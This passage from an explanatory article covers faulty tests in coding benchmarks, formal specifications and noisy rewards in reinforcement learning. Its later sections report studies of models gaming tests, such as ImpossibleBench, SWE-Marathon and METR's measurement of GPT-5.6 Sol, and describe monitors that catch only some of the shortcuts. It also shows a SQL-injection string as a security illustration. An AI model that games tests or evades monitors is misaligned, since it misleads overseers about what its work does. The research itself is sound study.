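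Adding tests can also introduce new unstated requirements. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that researchers who strengthened SWE-bench Verified with a system called SWE-ABS found on inspection that new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks depended on particular behaviour of the reference solution. They revised or removed those tests before the main evaluation.

### OpenAI's two audits

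To create SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks in 2024, with three engineers per task, and kept 500 that seemed clear and fair. By early 2026, progress on the benchmark had slowed, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the cause was the models or the tasks. It had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its model o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 runs.

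OpenAI concluded that at least 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious flaws. In 35.5%, the tests required specific implementation details, as in the Pylint example. In 18.8%, they checked extra functions that the task description doesn't mention, as in the SymPy example. The remaining 5.1% had other problems. In its summary, OpenAI describes all of these as tests that reject correct solutions, but only the first two categories, 54.3% in total, clearly fit that description.

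A model can also pass these tests by remembering the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from Django, requires a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from Django's release notes. If a developer filtered training data with such a test, patches from models that remembered the project's history would be more likely to be kept than equally good patches from models that didn't.

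OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Its developers, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), had tried to keep the tests from demanding what the task never stated. In *SWE-Bench Pro*, they describe having people add a list of requirements to each task and, where needed, the names of the functions and classes that the tests expect.

In July 2026, however, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. OpenAI screened all 731 public tasks automatically and flagged 286 for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers reviewed each flagged task separately, and based on their reviews 249 were broken, or 34.1%.

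OpenAI's figures don't show that the newer benchmark has half as many faulty tests. OpenAI chose the 138 Verified tasks because a model often failed them, and faulty tests are one reason models fail. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the full Verified benchmark, but the true share is likely higher because some of the other tasks are probably flawed too. The estimate for SWE-bench Pro covers the whole public set, but it also counts misleading descriptions and tests that are too lenient. For 9.4% of the tasks in that set, the main fault engineers named most often was lenient tests.

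The SWE-Gym figure of 55% also has a different basis, because it covers most of a training set that people hadn't screened as strictly as SWE-bench Verified. In that figure, a task counts as faulty if one assertion rejects one reasonable patch, even if most patches would pass.

Aggarwal and Hu applied the same method to both benchmarks, which allows a fairer comparison. They gave two models each task's description and tests, without the reference solution, and flagged the task if both models predicted that a reasonable fix would fail the tests.

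| Audit | Tasks covered | What counts as a fault | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, SWE-Gym | 2,001 of 2,438 | A test rejects a reasonable fix | 55% |
| OpenAI, SWE-bench Verified | 138 that o3 often failed | Serious flaws in tests or description | At least 59.4% |
| OpenAI, SWE-bench Pro | All 731 public tasks | Any serious flaw, including lenient tests | About 30% |
| Aggarwal and Hu, SWE-bench Verified | All 500 | Two models expect a reasonable fix to fail | 23% |
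| Aggarwal and Hu, SWE-bench Pro | All 731 public tasks | Two models expect a reasonable fix to fail | 35% |

By this method, SWE-bench Pro has more overly strict tests than SWE-bench Verified, despite its added requirements. The figure for SWE-bench Pro is less certain, though. On SWE-bench Verified, the models wrongly flagged only 4% of tasks that earlier evidence suggested were fair, but SWE-bench Pro had no comparable set of fair tasks to check them against.

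The models flagged 85% of the Verified tasks that none of the 30 best coding systems had solved, but only 5% of those that at least 90% of the systems had solved. An audit of frequently failed tasks will therefore produce a high rate of flagged tasks even if most of the benchmark is sound.

To test their flags, Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the suspicious requirements on SWE-bench Verified. They then reran 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the new behaviour, and 61% passed. Loosening any test lets more patches pass, so the researchers also loosened tests that neither model had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches on those tasks passed. Most of these patches came from five tasks. In four of those tasks, the patches that the researchers inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the original test was right to check.

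## Requirements that tests leave out, and what formal proofs add

Software engineers distinguish verification from validation, and they usually credit Barry Boehm with the distinction. Verifying a program means checking that it meets its specification, while validating it means checking that the specification describes what people wanted. In the `median` example, running the third test verified that the program returning the lower middle number broke the test's rule, but only validation could settle whether the program or the rule was wrong.

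The faulty tests discussed so far mostly concern which output a program gives for each input. People also want code that is readable, secure, pleasant to use and consistent with the rest of the project, but they often write no tests for these qualities.

### What maintainers reject

In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, which measures what AI systems can do, compared test results with the judgement of people who run software projects. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. Without knowing whether a model or a person had written each patch, the maintainers decided whether they would merge it.

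Such decisions vary between reviewers, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. A merge rate of 34%, for example, becomes 50%. After this adjustment, merge rates were on average 24 percentage points lower than benchmark scores, and roughly half of the passing patches weren't good enough to merge. The adjustment is fair if maintainers reject good patches from people and models equally often. However, they may have recognised some of the human patches, which would make the gap look too large.

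Some of the rejected patches worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the problem. GPT-5 did much worse on code quality than the Claude models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than its predecessor, but it also had more passing patches with functional faults.

Each model in METR's study had one attempt and no feedback, and METR expects that better prompting would fix many of the problems, so it doesn't conclude that models are unable to write code that maintainers would merge. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may also do better. But a developer who filters synthetic data by running tests also collects single attempts that passed and that nobody reviewed, and maintainers may reject a lot of that code.

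### Security

METR's maintainers had no separate category for security, which functional tests can easily miss. This function looks up a user in a database:

```python
def find_user(db, name):
    query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

A function that inserts a typed name directly into a database command can pass a test that looks up "Ada". But a visitor who types `' OR '1'='1` receives every user's records, because the database treats the typed text as part of the command. The same flaw causes an error for a customer called O'Brien, because the apostrophe ends the name early. A safe version sends the name to the database separately from the command. It returns the same record for Ada, so this test gives both versions the same reward.

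Programmers have known about this attack for decades and can write a test for it, but attacks that nobody has thought of are harder to test for. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, give the example of Shellshock, a security hole in the widely used Bash shell that went undiscovered for 25 years despite major testing efforts.

### Four kinds of verifier

The Qwen Team wrote *The Verification Horizon* largely about requirements that tests don't cover. The team wants a verifier to be scalable (cheap enough to use throughout training), faithful (close to what people really want) and robust (still accurate when developers train a model against it). It considers tests scalable and fairly robust, but thinks they capture little of what people want. Language models acting as judges capture more but are easier to exploit, and expert reviewers can't check enough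 samples. The team therefore tried a different verifier for each of four kinds of work:

| Work | Verifier | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs | Tests, plus a monitor that looks for shortcuts | Passes without a flagged shortcut rose from 40.2% to 60.5% |
| Building web pages | A model that scores the page in use | Score with human raters rose from 78 to 84 |
| Everyday programming | Users' reactions, which a model labels | SWE-bench Verified rose from 54.2% to 59.8% |
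| Building whole projects | An agent that inspects and runs the code | Benchmark score of 23.5, against 21.6 with randomly chosen data |

For bug fixes, the monitor reads a record of everything the agent did and penalises shortcuts such as looking up the original pull request. The trained model's total pass rate, which combines the two kinds of pass in the table, was 68.8% without the monitor and 61.1% with it. It fell because passes that relied on a flagged shortcut dropped from 28.6% of attempts to 0.6%. The team used the same monitor to penalise the model and to count the shortcuts, so the model may have learned some that the monitor doesn't recognise.

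For web pages, the team first had models score screenshots and source code against a checklist of about 26 items. These judges ranked eight coding models much as people did, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.91, but agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons. Ties may explain part of the disagreement. Such a judge can be good enough to compare models and still be a poor reward, because training depends on individual scores. Models also learned to raise their scores by writing longer code. The team's later judge is harder to exploit in this way because it tests how the page behaves. One model plans clicks and keystrokes, a browser carries them out, and another model scores the recording. The table's 6-point gain is relative to the model before fine-tuning, so some of it may come from the extra training.

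The user feedback came from senior engineers at the company who used a coding assistant daily. A model labelled 535,737 exchanges by the user's reaction. Excluding opening requests, 20% of reactions were negative and only 3.5% positive, because satisfied users mostly moved on to their next request. Training that pushed the model away from responses users disliked worked best. Ignoring those responses worked less well than ordinary fine-tuning on everything, which fits the earlier evidence that failed attempts contain much useful work. The Qwen Team considers users the most faithful verifiers because they know what they want. But users can react only to what they notice, and someone who looks up Ada and gets the right record won't notice the flaw in `find_user`.

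For whole projects, the evaluating agent turns a written description into a checklist and scores the code against it. Early versions sometimes judged the code without running it, repaired it before scoring it, or made excuses for failed tests. As the table shows, filtering with the final version helped when the training set was fixed at about 9,100 examples. Training for longer on all 19,050 unfiltered examples gave a still higher score of 24.8. The team also compared the evaluator's scores with the results of existing unit tests. Good agreement shows that the evaluator can predict test results, but not that it notices what tests leave out.

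The bug-fixing experiment gives some support to the Qwen Team's claim that developers must keep improving the verifier as the model improves. In the run without a monitor, the share of passes without shortcuts fell sharply late in training, even though the total pass rate could remain high. In the other run, an agent regularly searched recent attempts for new shortcuts, and the team added them to the monitor's list. But the team compared this updated monitor only with no monitor, so the results don't show how much worse a fixed monitor would have done.

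### Tasks that take weeks

On longer tasks, developers can combine several kinds of check. Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Marathon*, describe 20 tasks that they estimate would take an expert 40 to 400 hours. For some, existing software provides the right answers. One task is to write a tool that helps text editors analyse Java code, and the tool's output must match an established tool's on 68,186 tests.

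Another task is to build a copy of the messaging service Slack. The copy is run against 143 automated tests, including three that check how it handles a crash. An agent then operates the interface as a user would and scores it. The reward is the lower of the test score and the agent's score, so a copy with a perfect server but an unusable interface gets no reward, whereas an average would give it half marks.

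The researchers tested 13 combinations of agent and model, with models up to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The best combination succeeded on fewer than 30% of its attempts. Agents tried to exploit the environment or the verifier in 13.8% of the 1,300 runs, even though the researchers had used another agent to search each task for such weaknesses before accepting it.

### Proofs about every input

All these verifiers examine a sample of what a program does. In formal verification, a computer instead checks a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification on every allowed input. The specification of a function, called its *contract*, usually has two parts. The *precondition* *P* states which inputs the function must handle, and the *postcondition* *Q* states what must be true of the result. For a program *C*, the claim to prove is written

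{*P*} *C* {*Q*}

and means that whenever an input satisfies *P* and *C* finishes, the output satisfies *Q*. In Dafny, a language designed for verification, and Verus, a tool for the language Rust, an automatic solver does much of the proving once the programmer has added hints. In Lean, the programmer or model usually guides the proof step by step.

A short proof can cover all 2⁶⁴ inputs of a corrected `average` function. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the proof only has to work for this one program. An attempt to prove the original version correct would fail because of the overflow.

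Suppose, however, that someone adds a precondition requiring *a* + *b* to fit into 32 bits. The faulty function now meets its contract on every allowed input, so the proof succeeds, even though the unchanged program still overflows when the sum doesn't fit.

### A specification for sorting

A postcondition that requires too little can also let a useless program through, such as the sorting program that always returns an empty list. Here it is in Dafny, with a postcondition that the output must be in ascending order:

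```dafny
method Sort(xs: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |r| ==> r[i] <= r[j]
{
  r := [];
}
```

Dafny accepts this program, because an empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order. Stronger postconditions rule out more wrong answers:

| The output must be in order and | Allowed outputs for 3, 1, 2 include |
|---|---|
| nothing else | an empty list |
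| have the same length as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| have the same length and contain only numbers from the input | 1, 1, 1 |
| contain each number exactly as often as the input does | only 1, 2, 3 |

The last row requires the output to be a *permutation* of the input, meaning the same numbers in any order. If count(*v*, *xs*) is how often the value *v* occurs in *xs*, the condition is

count(*v*, *r*) = count(*v*, *xs*) for every *v*

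For any list of numbers, exactly one output is both in order and a permutation of the input. A proof that a program meets both conditions therefore shows that it sorts every list correctly, which no number of tests could show.

Even this contract can leave out something a user wants. If the program sorts emails by sender, two emails from the same person may appear in either order, but a user might expect the newest first. The contract also doesn't limit how long the program takes. A program could try every possible order until it found the right one, which for 20 different numbers could mean checking more than two quintillion orders.

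### How well models write proofs

Models can prove that a program meets a given specification without being able to write a good specification, so benchmark results need careful interpretation. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan et al., 2025) measured the two abilities separately on 189 small tasks in Lean. With one attempt at each, OpenAI's o3 wrote correct code for 72.6% of the tasks, an adequate specification for 52.3%, and a valid proof for only 4.9%. Letting a model revise its proof up to 64 times after seeing Lean's error messages raised the proof rate to at most 20.1%.

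Models have since become much better at proofs. In *P³* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro produced both a program and an accepted proof for 59.3% of the same tasks, and for 72.0% when it planned the two together. It could revise its work many times, so these figures aren't directly comparable with o3's 4.9%. It was also given the formal specification, so the results don't measure whether it can write one.

Bursuc and colleagues supplied the specifications too, in a benchmark with thousands of tasks in each of three languages. In 2025, the best single model solved 67.5% of the Dafny tasks they tested, 30.9% of the Verus tasks and 17.9% of the Lean tasks. Their headline figures of 82%, 44% and 27% are higher because a task counts as solved if any of nine models solved it.

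The researchers also inspected a small sample of the successful solutions, five for each combination of language and task source. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and a model had translated another 15% poorly from a different language. So in roughly a quarter of the sample, a valid proof established something other than what the task was meant to require. Models given a weak specification in Dafny often met it with a trivial program, like the one that returns an empty list. To keep models from cheating more directly, the researchers blocked them from changing the postcondition or using commands that make the checker assume something false, from which it can prove anything.

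CLEVER, another 2025 benchmark, has 161 tasks. In each, a model must write a specification, prove it equivalent to a reference specification, write the program and prove the program correct. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, a 2026 audit, found no later system that had beaten the original result on the whole sequence. It also reports that a specialised system reached 54.0% on the correctness proofs alone, using programs that people had already checked. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) points out that proving two specifications equivalent is very hard in itself. A model can therefore write a good specification and still fail the task.

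### How well models write specifications

Formal specifications don't have to be complete to be useful. *Intent Formalization* (2026) describes an experiment on hundreds of real bugs in Java projects, in which postconditions written by models caught one bug in eight. But if a developer uses proofs to select training data, a weak specification lets wrong programs into the dataset.

*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens when models write the contracts. Five models wrote contracts and proofs for 762 Rust functions, and Verus accepted about half of the 13,716 results. One function was supposed to return the shortest list in a collection. The model's contract required a result of the right length but didn't require it to come from the collection. If the collection contained [1, 2] and [3], the contract would allow [9].

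The researchers compared each contract with a reference contract, whose precondition *P*₀ and postcondition *Q*₀ they took to be right. They asked Verus to prove four implications:

- *P*₀ ⇒ *P*, so the new contract covers every input that the reference covers.
- *P* ⇒ *P*₀, so it covers no others.
- *Q* ⇒ *Q*₀, so it guarantees at least as much about the output.
- *Q*₀ ⇒ *Q*, so it guarantees no more.

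In the list example, the third implication fails. The researchers also tried the contracts on sample inputs and outputs, and checked for preconditions that no input could satisfy and postconditions that every output would satisfy.

Only 42.3% of the accepted contracts passed all these checks. The others weren't necessarily wrong, because Verus can fail to prove an implication that is true. For about 24% of the accepted contracts, the researchers had firmer evidence of a fault, usually a specific input and output that the contract handled wrongly.

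A model can get more proofs accepted without writing better contracts. Verus accepted 24 percentage points more of DeepSeek-Reasoner's results than of Llama 4 Maverick's, but the two models' contracts matched the references about equally often. Both models are fairly old, and newer ones may write better contracts. Still, the result suggests that if developers reward a model for verified programs and let it write its own contracts, the model could raise its score by writing contracts that are easier to meet.

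Ordinary tests can help catch errors in formal specifications. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 wrote contracts for Dafny programs, and some were wrong even though the programs met them. The researchers then checked the contracts against tests with deliberately wrong outputs, and the model had to try again if a contract allowed one of these outputs.

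Sample inputs and outputs don't catch every fault in a contract. When Wang and colleagues altered contracts known to be equivalent to the references, the samples exposed 81.8% of the changes. Of the models' contracts that passed all the available samples, Verus could prove only 63.2% equivalent to the reference.

Some of the reference contracts were faulty too. The researchers reviewed 61 of the 762 more closely and judged 36 probably defective. One lacked a guarantee about the output, and 11 of the models' contracts had failed the comparison with it. When the researchers restored the guarantee, 10 of the 11 were equivalent to the corrected version, which means they had failed because they included the requirement missing from the reference.

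## What wrong test results do in reinforcement learning

Tests and formal contracts both produce some wrong verdicts. In a filtered dataset, a wrong verdict adds or removes one example. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from each verdict before it writes the next attempts, so a mistake can affect all the training that follows. The harm depends largely on whether the tests repeat the mistake.

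### How GRPO uses test results

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) compares attempts at the same task. The model writes a group of attempts, often eight, and the tests give each one a reward *r*, here 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Each attempt then gets a score called its *advantage*:

advantage = (*r* − mean reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards in the group)

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely, and a larger advantage in either direction produces a larger change.

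Suppose two of eight attempts pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each passing attempt scores (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or +1.73, and each failing attempt scores (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or −0.58. Other results give these scores:

| Attempts that pass | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 of 8 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
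| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| None or all | 0 | 0 |

If every attempt passes or every attempt fails, each reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group.

A passing program gets a larger advantage when fewer programs in its group pass. On a hard task, a wrong program may be the only one that passes, and its advantage is then +2.65, the highest possible in a group of eight. If the tests instead reject the only correct program, the whole group fails, which wastes computing power but doesn't mislead the model. On easy tasks, false negatives are the bigger danger. If seven correct programs pass and the tests wrongly reject the eighth, that program's advantage is −2.65.

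### Random errors

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) works out what happens over many such updates if the errors are random. It assumes that all correct programs pass at one rate, the TPR, and all wrong programs at another, the FPR.

Let *p* be the chance that the model writes a wrong program for some task. The share of its attempts that pass is then

*q* = (1 − *p*)·TPR + *p*·FPR

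In a large group, the mean reward is *q* and the standard deviation is σ = √(*q*(1 − *q*)). A correct program has an average advantage of (TPR − *q*)/σ, and a wrong one has an average advantage of (FPR − *q*)/σ. When we subtract the second from the first, *q* cancels in the numerator:

difference = (TPR − FPR)/σ = *J*/σ

*J* = TPR − FPR is called Youden's index. It is 1 for perfect tests and 0 for tests that accept correct and wrong programs at the same rate. It is 0.85 for the tests in the earlier purity example, which accepted 95% of correct programs and 10% of wrong ones.

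In the simplest version of the theory, the chance of a wrong program then changes at the rate

d*p*/d*t* = −η · (*J*/σ) · *p*²(1 − *p*)²

where η is the learning rate. One factor of *p*(1 − *p*) is there because the model needs both correct and wrong attempts to compare. The other is there because a probability close to 0 or 1 barely moves when the model's parameters change a little. If the model never writes a correct program, *p* is 1 and it can't start learning.

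Everything on the right-hand side except *J* is positive, so wrong programs become rarer when *J* is positive and come to dominate when it is negative. Random errors that leave *J* positive slow training but don't reverse its direction. With *J* at 0.5, training takes roughly twice as many steps.

The same difference, TPR − FPR, determined whether filtering improved a dataset. But a developer filters a dataset only once, so the improvement is limited. Reinforcement learning repeats the comparison thousands of times, so in this theory even poor tests would eventually bring the model close to perfect accuracy.

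Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems. They ran each program against its tests and then changed some of the results at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems. After 1,410 steps, averaged over five runs, it solved:

| Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | *J* | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
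| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changed where the theory predicted. But the runs with more noise were still behind when training stopped, so the experiment doesn't show that noise only slows learning. Rad and colleagues say they can't tell where the runs would have ended up.

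The two rows with a *J* of 0.3 differ because σ is smaller when passes are rare, so each pass moves the model further. According to the formula, the push at the model's starting accuracy is more than twice as strong with tests that reject many correct programs as with tests that accept many wrong ones. In groups of eight, the difference shrinks to about a quarter. The theory predicts the opposite order late in training, so the ranking might not hold in a longer run.

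Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that a larger model, Qwen3 8B, was quite tolerant of wrong test results. They trained it on MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with three tests each, and rewarded it for the share of tests passed. In their main experiment, they picked some groups of attempts at random and inverted every test result in them.

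With clean rewards, the model's average score on a separate validation set rose from about 49 to 89.0 out of 100. With noisy rewards, the final score stayed within 1 point of 89.0 at every noise rate tested up to 20%. It was 2 points lower at 30% noise and substantially lower from 40%. These estimates are rough, because the validation set has only 90 problems and each setting had between three and six runs. At 20% noise, the 95% confidence interval for the difference from clean rewards runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

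Inverting a whole group is also an unusually mild kind of error, because it only reverses the sign of every advantage. If 20% of groups are inverted, their updates point in exactly the opposite direction and cancel part of the others, which leaves 60% of the clean update on average. The model learns nothing from a group of eight failures, and it still learns nothing if they are all marked as successes.

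If the results of separate attempts are inverted instead, the model can be rewarded for a failed attempt even when all eight attempts in a group fail. At a noise rate of 10%, there is a 57% chance that at least one of the eight is marked as a pass, and a lone false pass scores +2.65. In the experiments, inverting separate attempts at this rate left the final score 2 points lower than inverting whole groups did, but the size of the gap is uncertain with only two runs.

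Other studies found less tolerance for wrong rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty verifiers and concludes that random errors mostly slow learning, but also lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed. In one of the mathematics experiments it covers, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the researchers reversed the rewards on 30% of questions. *J* was still 0.4, so the model should have kept improving according to Rad and colleagues' rule.

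### The same wrong program every time

In their random-noise experiments, Rad and Plesner both drew new errors each time the model returned to a problem. A weak test suite repeats the same errors, so the `median` program that computes the mean will pass its three tests every time.

Random errors cancel out because a wrong program that passes once by chance will usually fail the next time. If the tests accepted wrong programs at random 10% of the time, the program that computes the mean would fail nine times in ten, and those failures would gradually make the model less likely to write it. The actual tests always accept it, so the model never gets that correction.

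Suppose that in a group of eight attempts, two compute the median correctly, one computes the mean, and five fail. Three attempts earn a reward of 1, so the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484:

- Each correct program scores (1 − 0.375)/0.484 = +1.29.
- The program that computes the mean scores (1 − 0.375)/0.484 = +1.29.
- Each failing program scores (0 − 0.375)/0.484 = −0.77.

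Only the reward in the formula depends on the program, and it is 1 for both kinds of passing program. The correct programs would have scored +1.73 if the mean program had failed, so its passing also lowers their score.

*J* does not show this problem because it averages over all wrong programs. A test suite can have a *J* of 0.85 and still accept one particular wrong program every time. That program and a correct one then have the same pass rate, so the reward does not favor either.

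The effect of a gap in the tests may depend on which kind of program the model already tends to write. In Rad and colleagues' theory, when several kinds of program earn the same reward, the one that was most common at the start tends to displace the others. A model that usually computes the median correctly could therefore become more reliable even though the tests also accept the mean, while a model that usually computes the mean would get worse.

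Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied consistent errors by planting them in a checker for the addition and subtraction of long decimals. They knew the right answer to every question, so they could follow a model's true accuracy while training it on faulty rewards. The models had 1.7 billion and 7 billion parameters. With a perfect checker, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%.

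Consistent false negatives mostly delayed learning. When the checker rejected correct answers in a common format, the models stopped using that format and then improved almost as usual. Even a checker that rejected every answer in English only delayed them. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other found a way around the language detector.

False positives did more lasting damage. One checker accepted answers that were close to the right one. Within about 50 steps, nearly every attempt earned the reward, which left the model with nothing to compare, and its accuracy stopped rising well short of the usual level. Other checkers accepted any answer containing a particular word. The 7-billion-parameter model also stalled when that word was "Certainly", and its accuracy fell almost to zero when the word was "python".

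The two words had such different effects because of the behaviour that came with them. A model that began with "Certainly" then reasoned about the sum normally, while a model that wrote "python" produced a short program it could not run and made up the result.

Egashira and colleagues measure this with the *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that a perfect checker would give to attempts containing the pattern. A common pattern with a negative conditional advantage tends to cause collapse, and one with a positive value tends to cause a plateau. Rare patterns with a negative value mostly disappear before they do harm.

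These checkers never rejected a correct answer, so *J* was 1 − FPR and could never be negative. By Rad and colleagues' rule, the model should have kept learning. The rule fails here because it treats all wrong answers alike. These models could switch from wrong answers that the checker rejected to wrong answers that it accepted. As they did, the false positive rate rose, so a low rate at the start of training did little to show that a checker was safe. In one comparison, a checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer did more harm than one that accepted them on both sides, although it began with fewer false positives.

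When the researchers used a perfect checker in one step out of ten, the models that had stalled mostly recovered, but preventing the collapse required a perfect checker in every second step. The equivalent for code might be to run a slow but thorough test suite from time to time, although Egashira and colleagues tested only arithmetic.

### A real test suite with holes

Planted errors can show what problems are possible, but not how often real tests cause them. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured this for MBPP without planting any errors. Zhang preregistered the experiment, fixing the main analysis before collecting the results.

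Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 MBPP tasks in two ways:

- The "leaky" runs used the original tests, about three per task.
- The "hardened" runs used the extra tests from EvalPlus, about 105 per task.

Everything else was the same, with five random seeds and 400 training steps for each. Zhang then gave both sets of models 292 other tasks and scored their solutions with the extra tests.

The models trained on the original tests did almost as well. Their solve rate on the new tasks was 0.20 percentage points lower, with a 95% upper confidence bound of 0.75 points on the gap. Zhang had decided in advance to call the harm small if this bound was below 1.5 points.

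The result seems less reassuring given how little the models learned. Training improved them by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on new MBPP tasks and by 1.6 to 1.7 points on the others, so a loss of 0.75 points would be a large part of the gain. The published totals also imply 6,400 attempts per run, or about 26 per task, which left the models little time to develop a bad habit.

The original tests rewarded a lot of wrong code. Before training, Zhang sampled only 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. On the 77 training tasks where this check found signs of leaky tests, 45.9% of the attempts rewarded during training failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the remaining tasks. The check predicted well where training would reward false positives, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

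Failing an extra test doesn't prove that a program is wrong, because the extra tests contain errors too. Zhang classified all 2,821 rewarded false positives and judged 47.6% of them truly wrong. The others failed because of an incorrect extra test, an input that the task doesn't allow, a difference in convention or a time limit. The interval around the 47.6% is wide, from 36% to 61%, because a few tasks account for many of the cases. The figure started at 68.8% and fell as Zhang refined the rules. Zhang didn't preregister this classification.

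Training didn't make the wrong programs more common; they made up about 15% of rewarded attempts in the last quarter of training, much as in the first. Most of their characteristic wrong outputs also appeared in samples from models without this training. Zhang concludes that the leaky tests rewarded mistakes the models were already making, and that the models learned few new ones.

Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models and got broadly similar results. In some groups, only wrong programs passed, so all the positive advantage went to wrong code. These made up about 12% of the groups with any pass in the main runs. Longer runs of 800 steps showed no growth in this share, although for one of the two models the test was too weak to rule out a modest rise.

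One planted error ruined Egashira's model, while thousands of natural errors did little harm to Zhang's. The most likely reason is that a model could gain reward from the planted error more widely than from any one of the natural errors.

Writing "python" earned a reward on every arithmetic question, so the model had to learn only one habit. Computing the mean, by contrast, earns a reward on the `median` task and almost nowhere else. Gaps that occur naturally in tests differ from task to task, so a model that learns to exploit one gains little on the next.

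Faulty tests can still cost more than Zhang's result suggests, as the Cohere and SWE-Gym training experiments indicate.

### Test gaming

Some habits do earn reward on every task. *Test gaming* means passing the tests by a route that doesn't solve the task. GRPO would give a program that games the tests the same advantage as the program that computes the mean, which is an honest mistake. But a model can often reuse the gaming trick on other tasks, unlike the mistake.

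Gaming is hard to measure on ordinary tasks because somebody has to decide whether each passing program is a real solution. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by making honest success impossible. It takes tasks from LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench and changes the tests to contradict the description. For example, a changed test for `median` might require the median of 3, 1 and 2 to be 3. A program that follows the description returns 2 and fails, so any program that passes must violate the description.

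The benchmark has two versions of each task. In the "one-off" version, one expected value is wrong. In the "conflicting" version, the tests contain both the original requirement and one that contradicts it. A model wrote the test changes, and for SWE-bench the researchers discarded any changed task that the accepted fix or an empty patch could still pass. The researchers instructed the models being tested to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if the tests were wrong.

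GPT-5 nevertheless passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. On one-off LiveCodeBench tasks, which are short and self-contained, it passed only 2.9%. More capable models generally cheated more, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. These models all date from 2025, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

Cheating rates also depended heavily on the instructions. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, the strictest wording reduced GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%. When the researchers let models flag a faulty task and stop, GPT-5's rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, though Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero but also lowered scores on the ordinary tasks.

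Since honest success was impossible, these figures don't show how often models cheat on tasks they can solve. But training sets contain many tasks that are nearly impossible, such as the SWE-Gym tasks whose tests reject reasonable fixes. If seven honest attempts at such a task fail and one attempt games the tests, the gaming attempt scores +2.65. False negatives mostly caused delays in the arithmetic experiments, but here they can make cheating the only behaviour that gets rewarded.

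The Qwen Team's bug-fixing model often took shortcuts when no monitor penalised them. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, however, language models acting as monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42% to 65% on the more complex SWE-bench tasks.

Zhang cites a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues as evidence that a model that learns to hack its reward can become broadly misaligned, meaning that it acts against people's intentions in other ways too. Zhang points out that ordinary false positives don't involve the cheating behind that result, and the leaky-suite experiment didn't test whether they have a similar effect. If the distinction holds, a program that computes the mean by mistake is much less worrying than one that games the tests, even though both earn the same reward.

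Gaming also makes it difficult to say how capable a model is. METR (2026) ran into this in June when it tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The estimate depended on how it scored those attempts:

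| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
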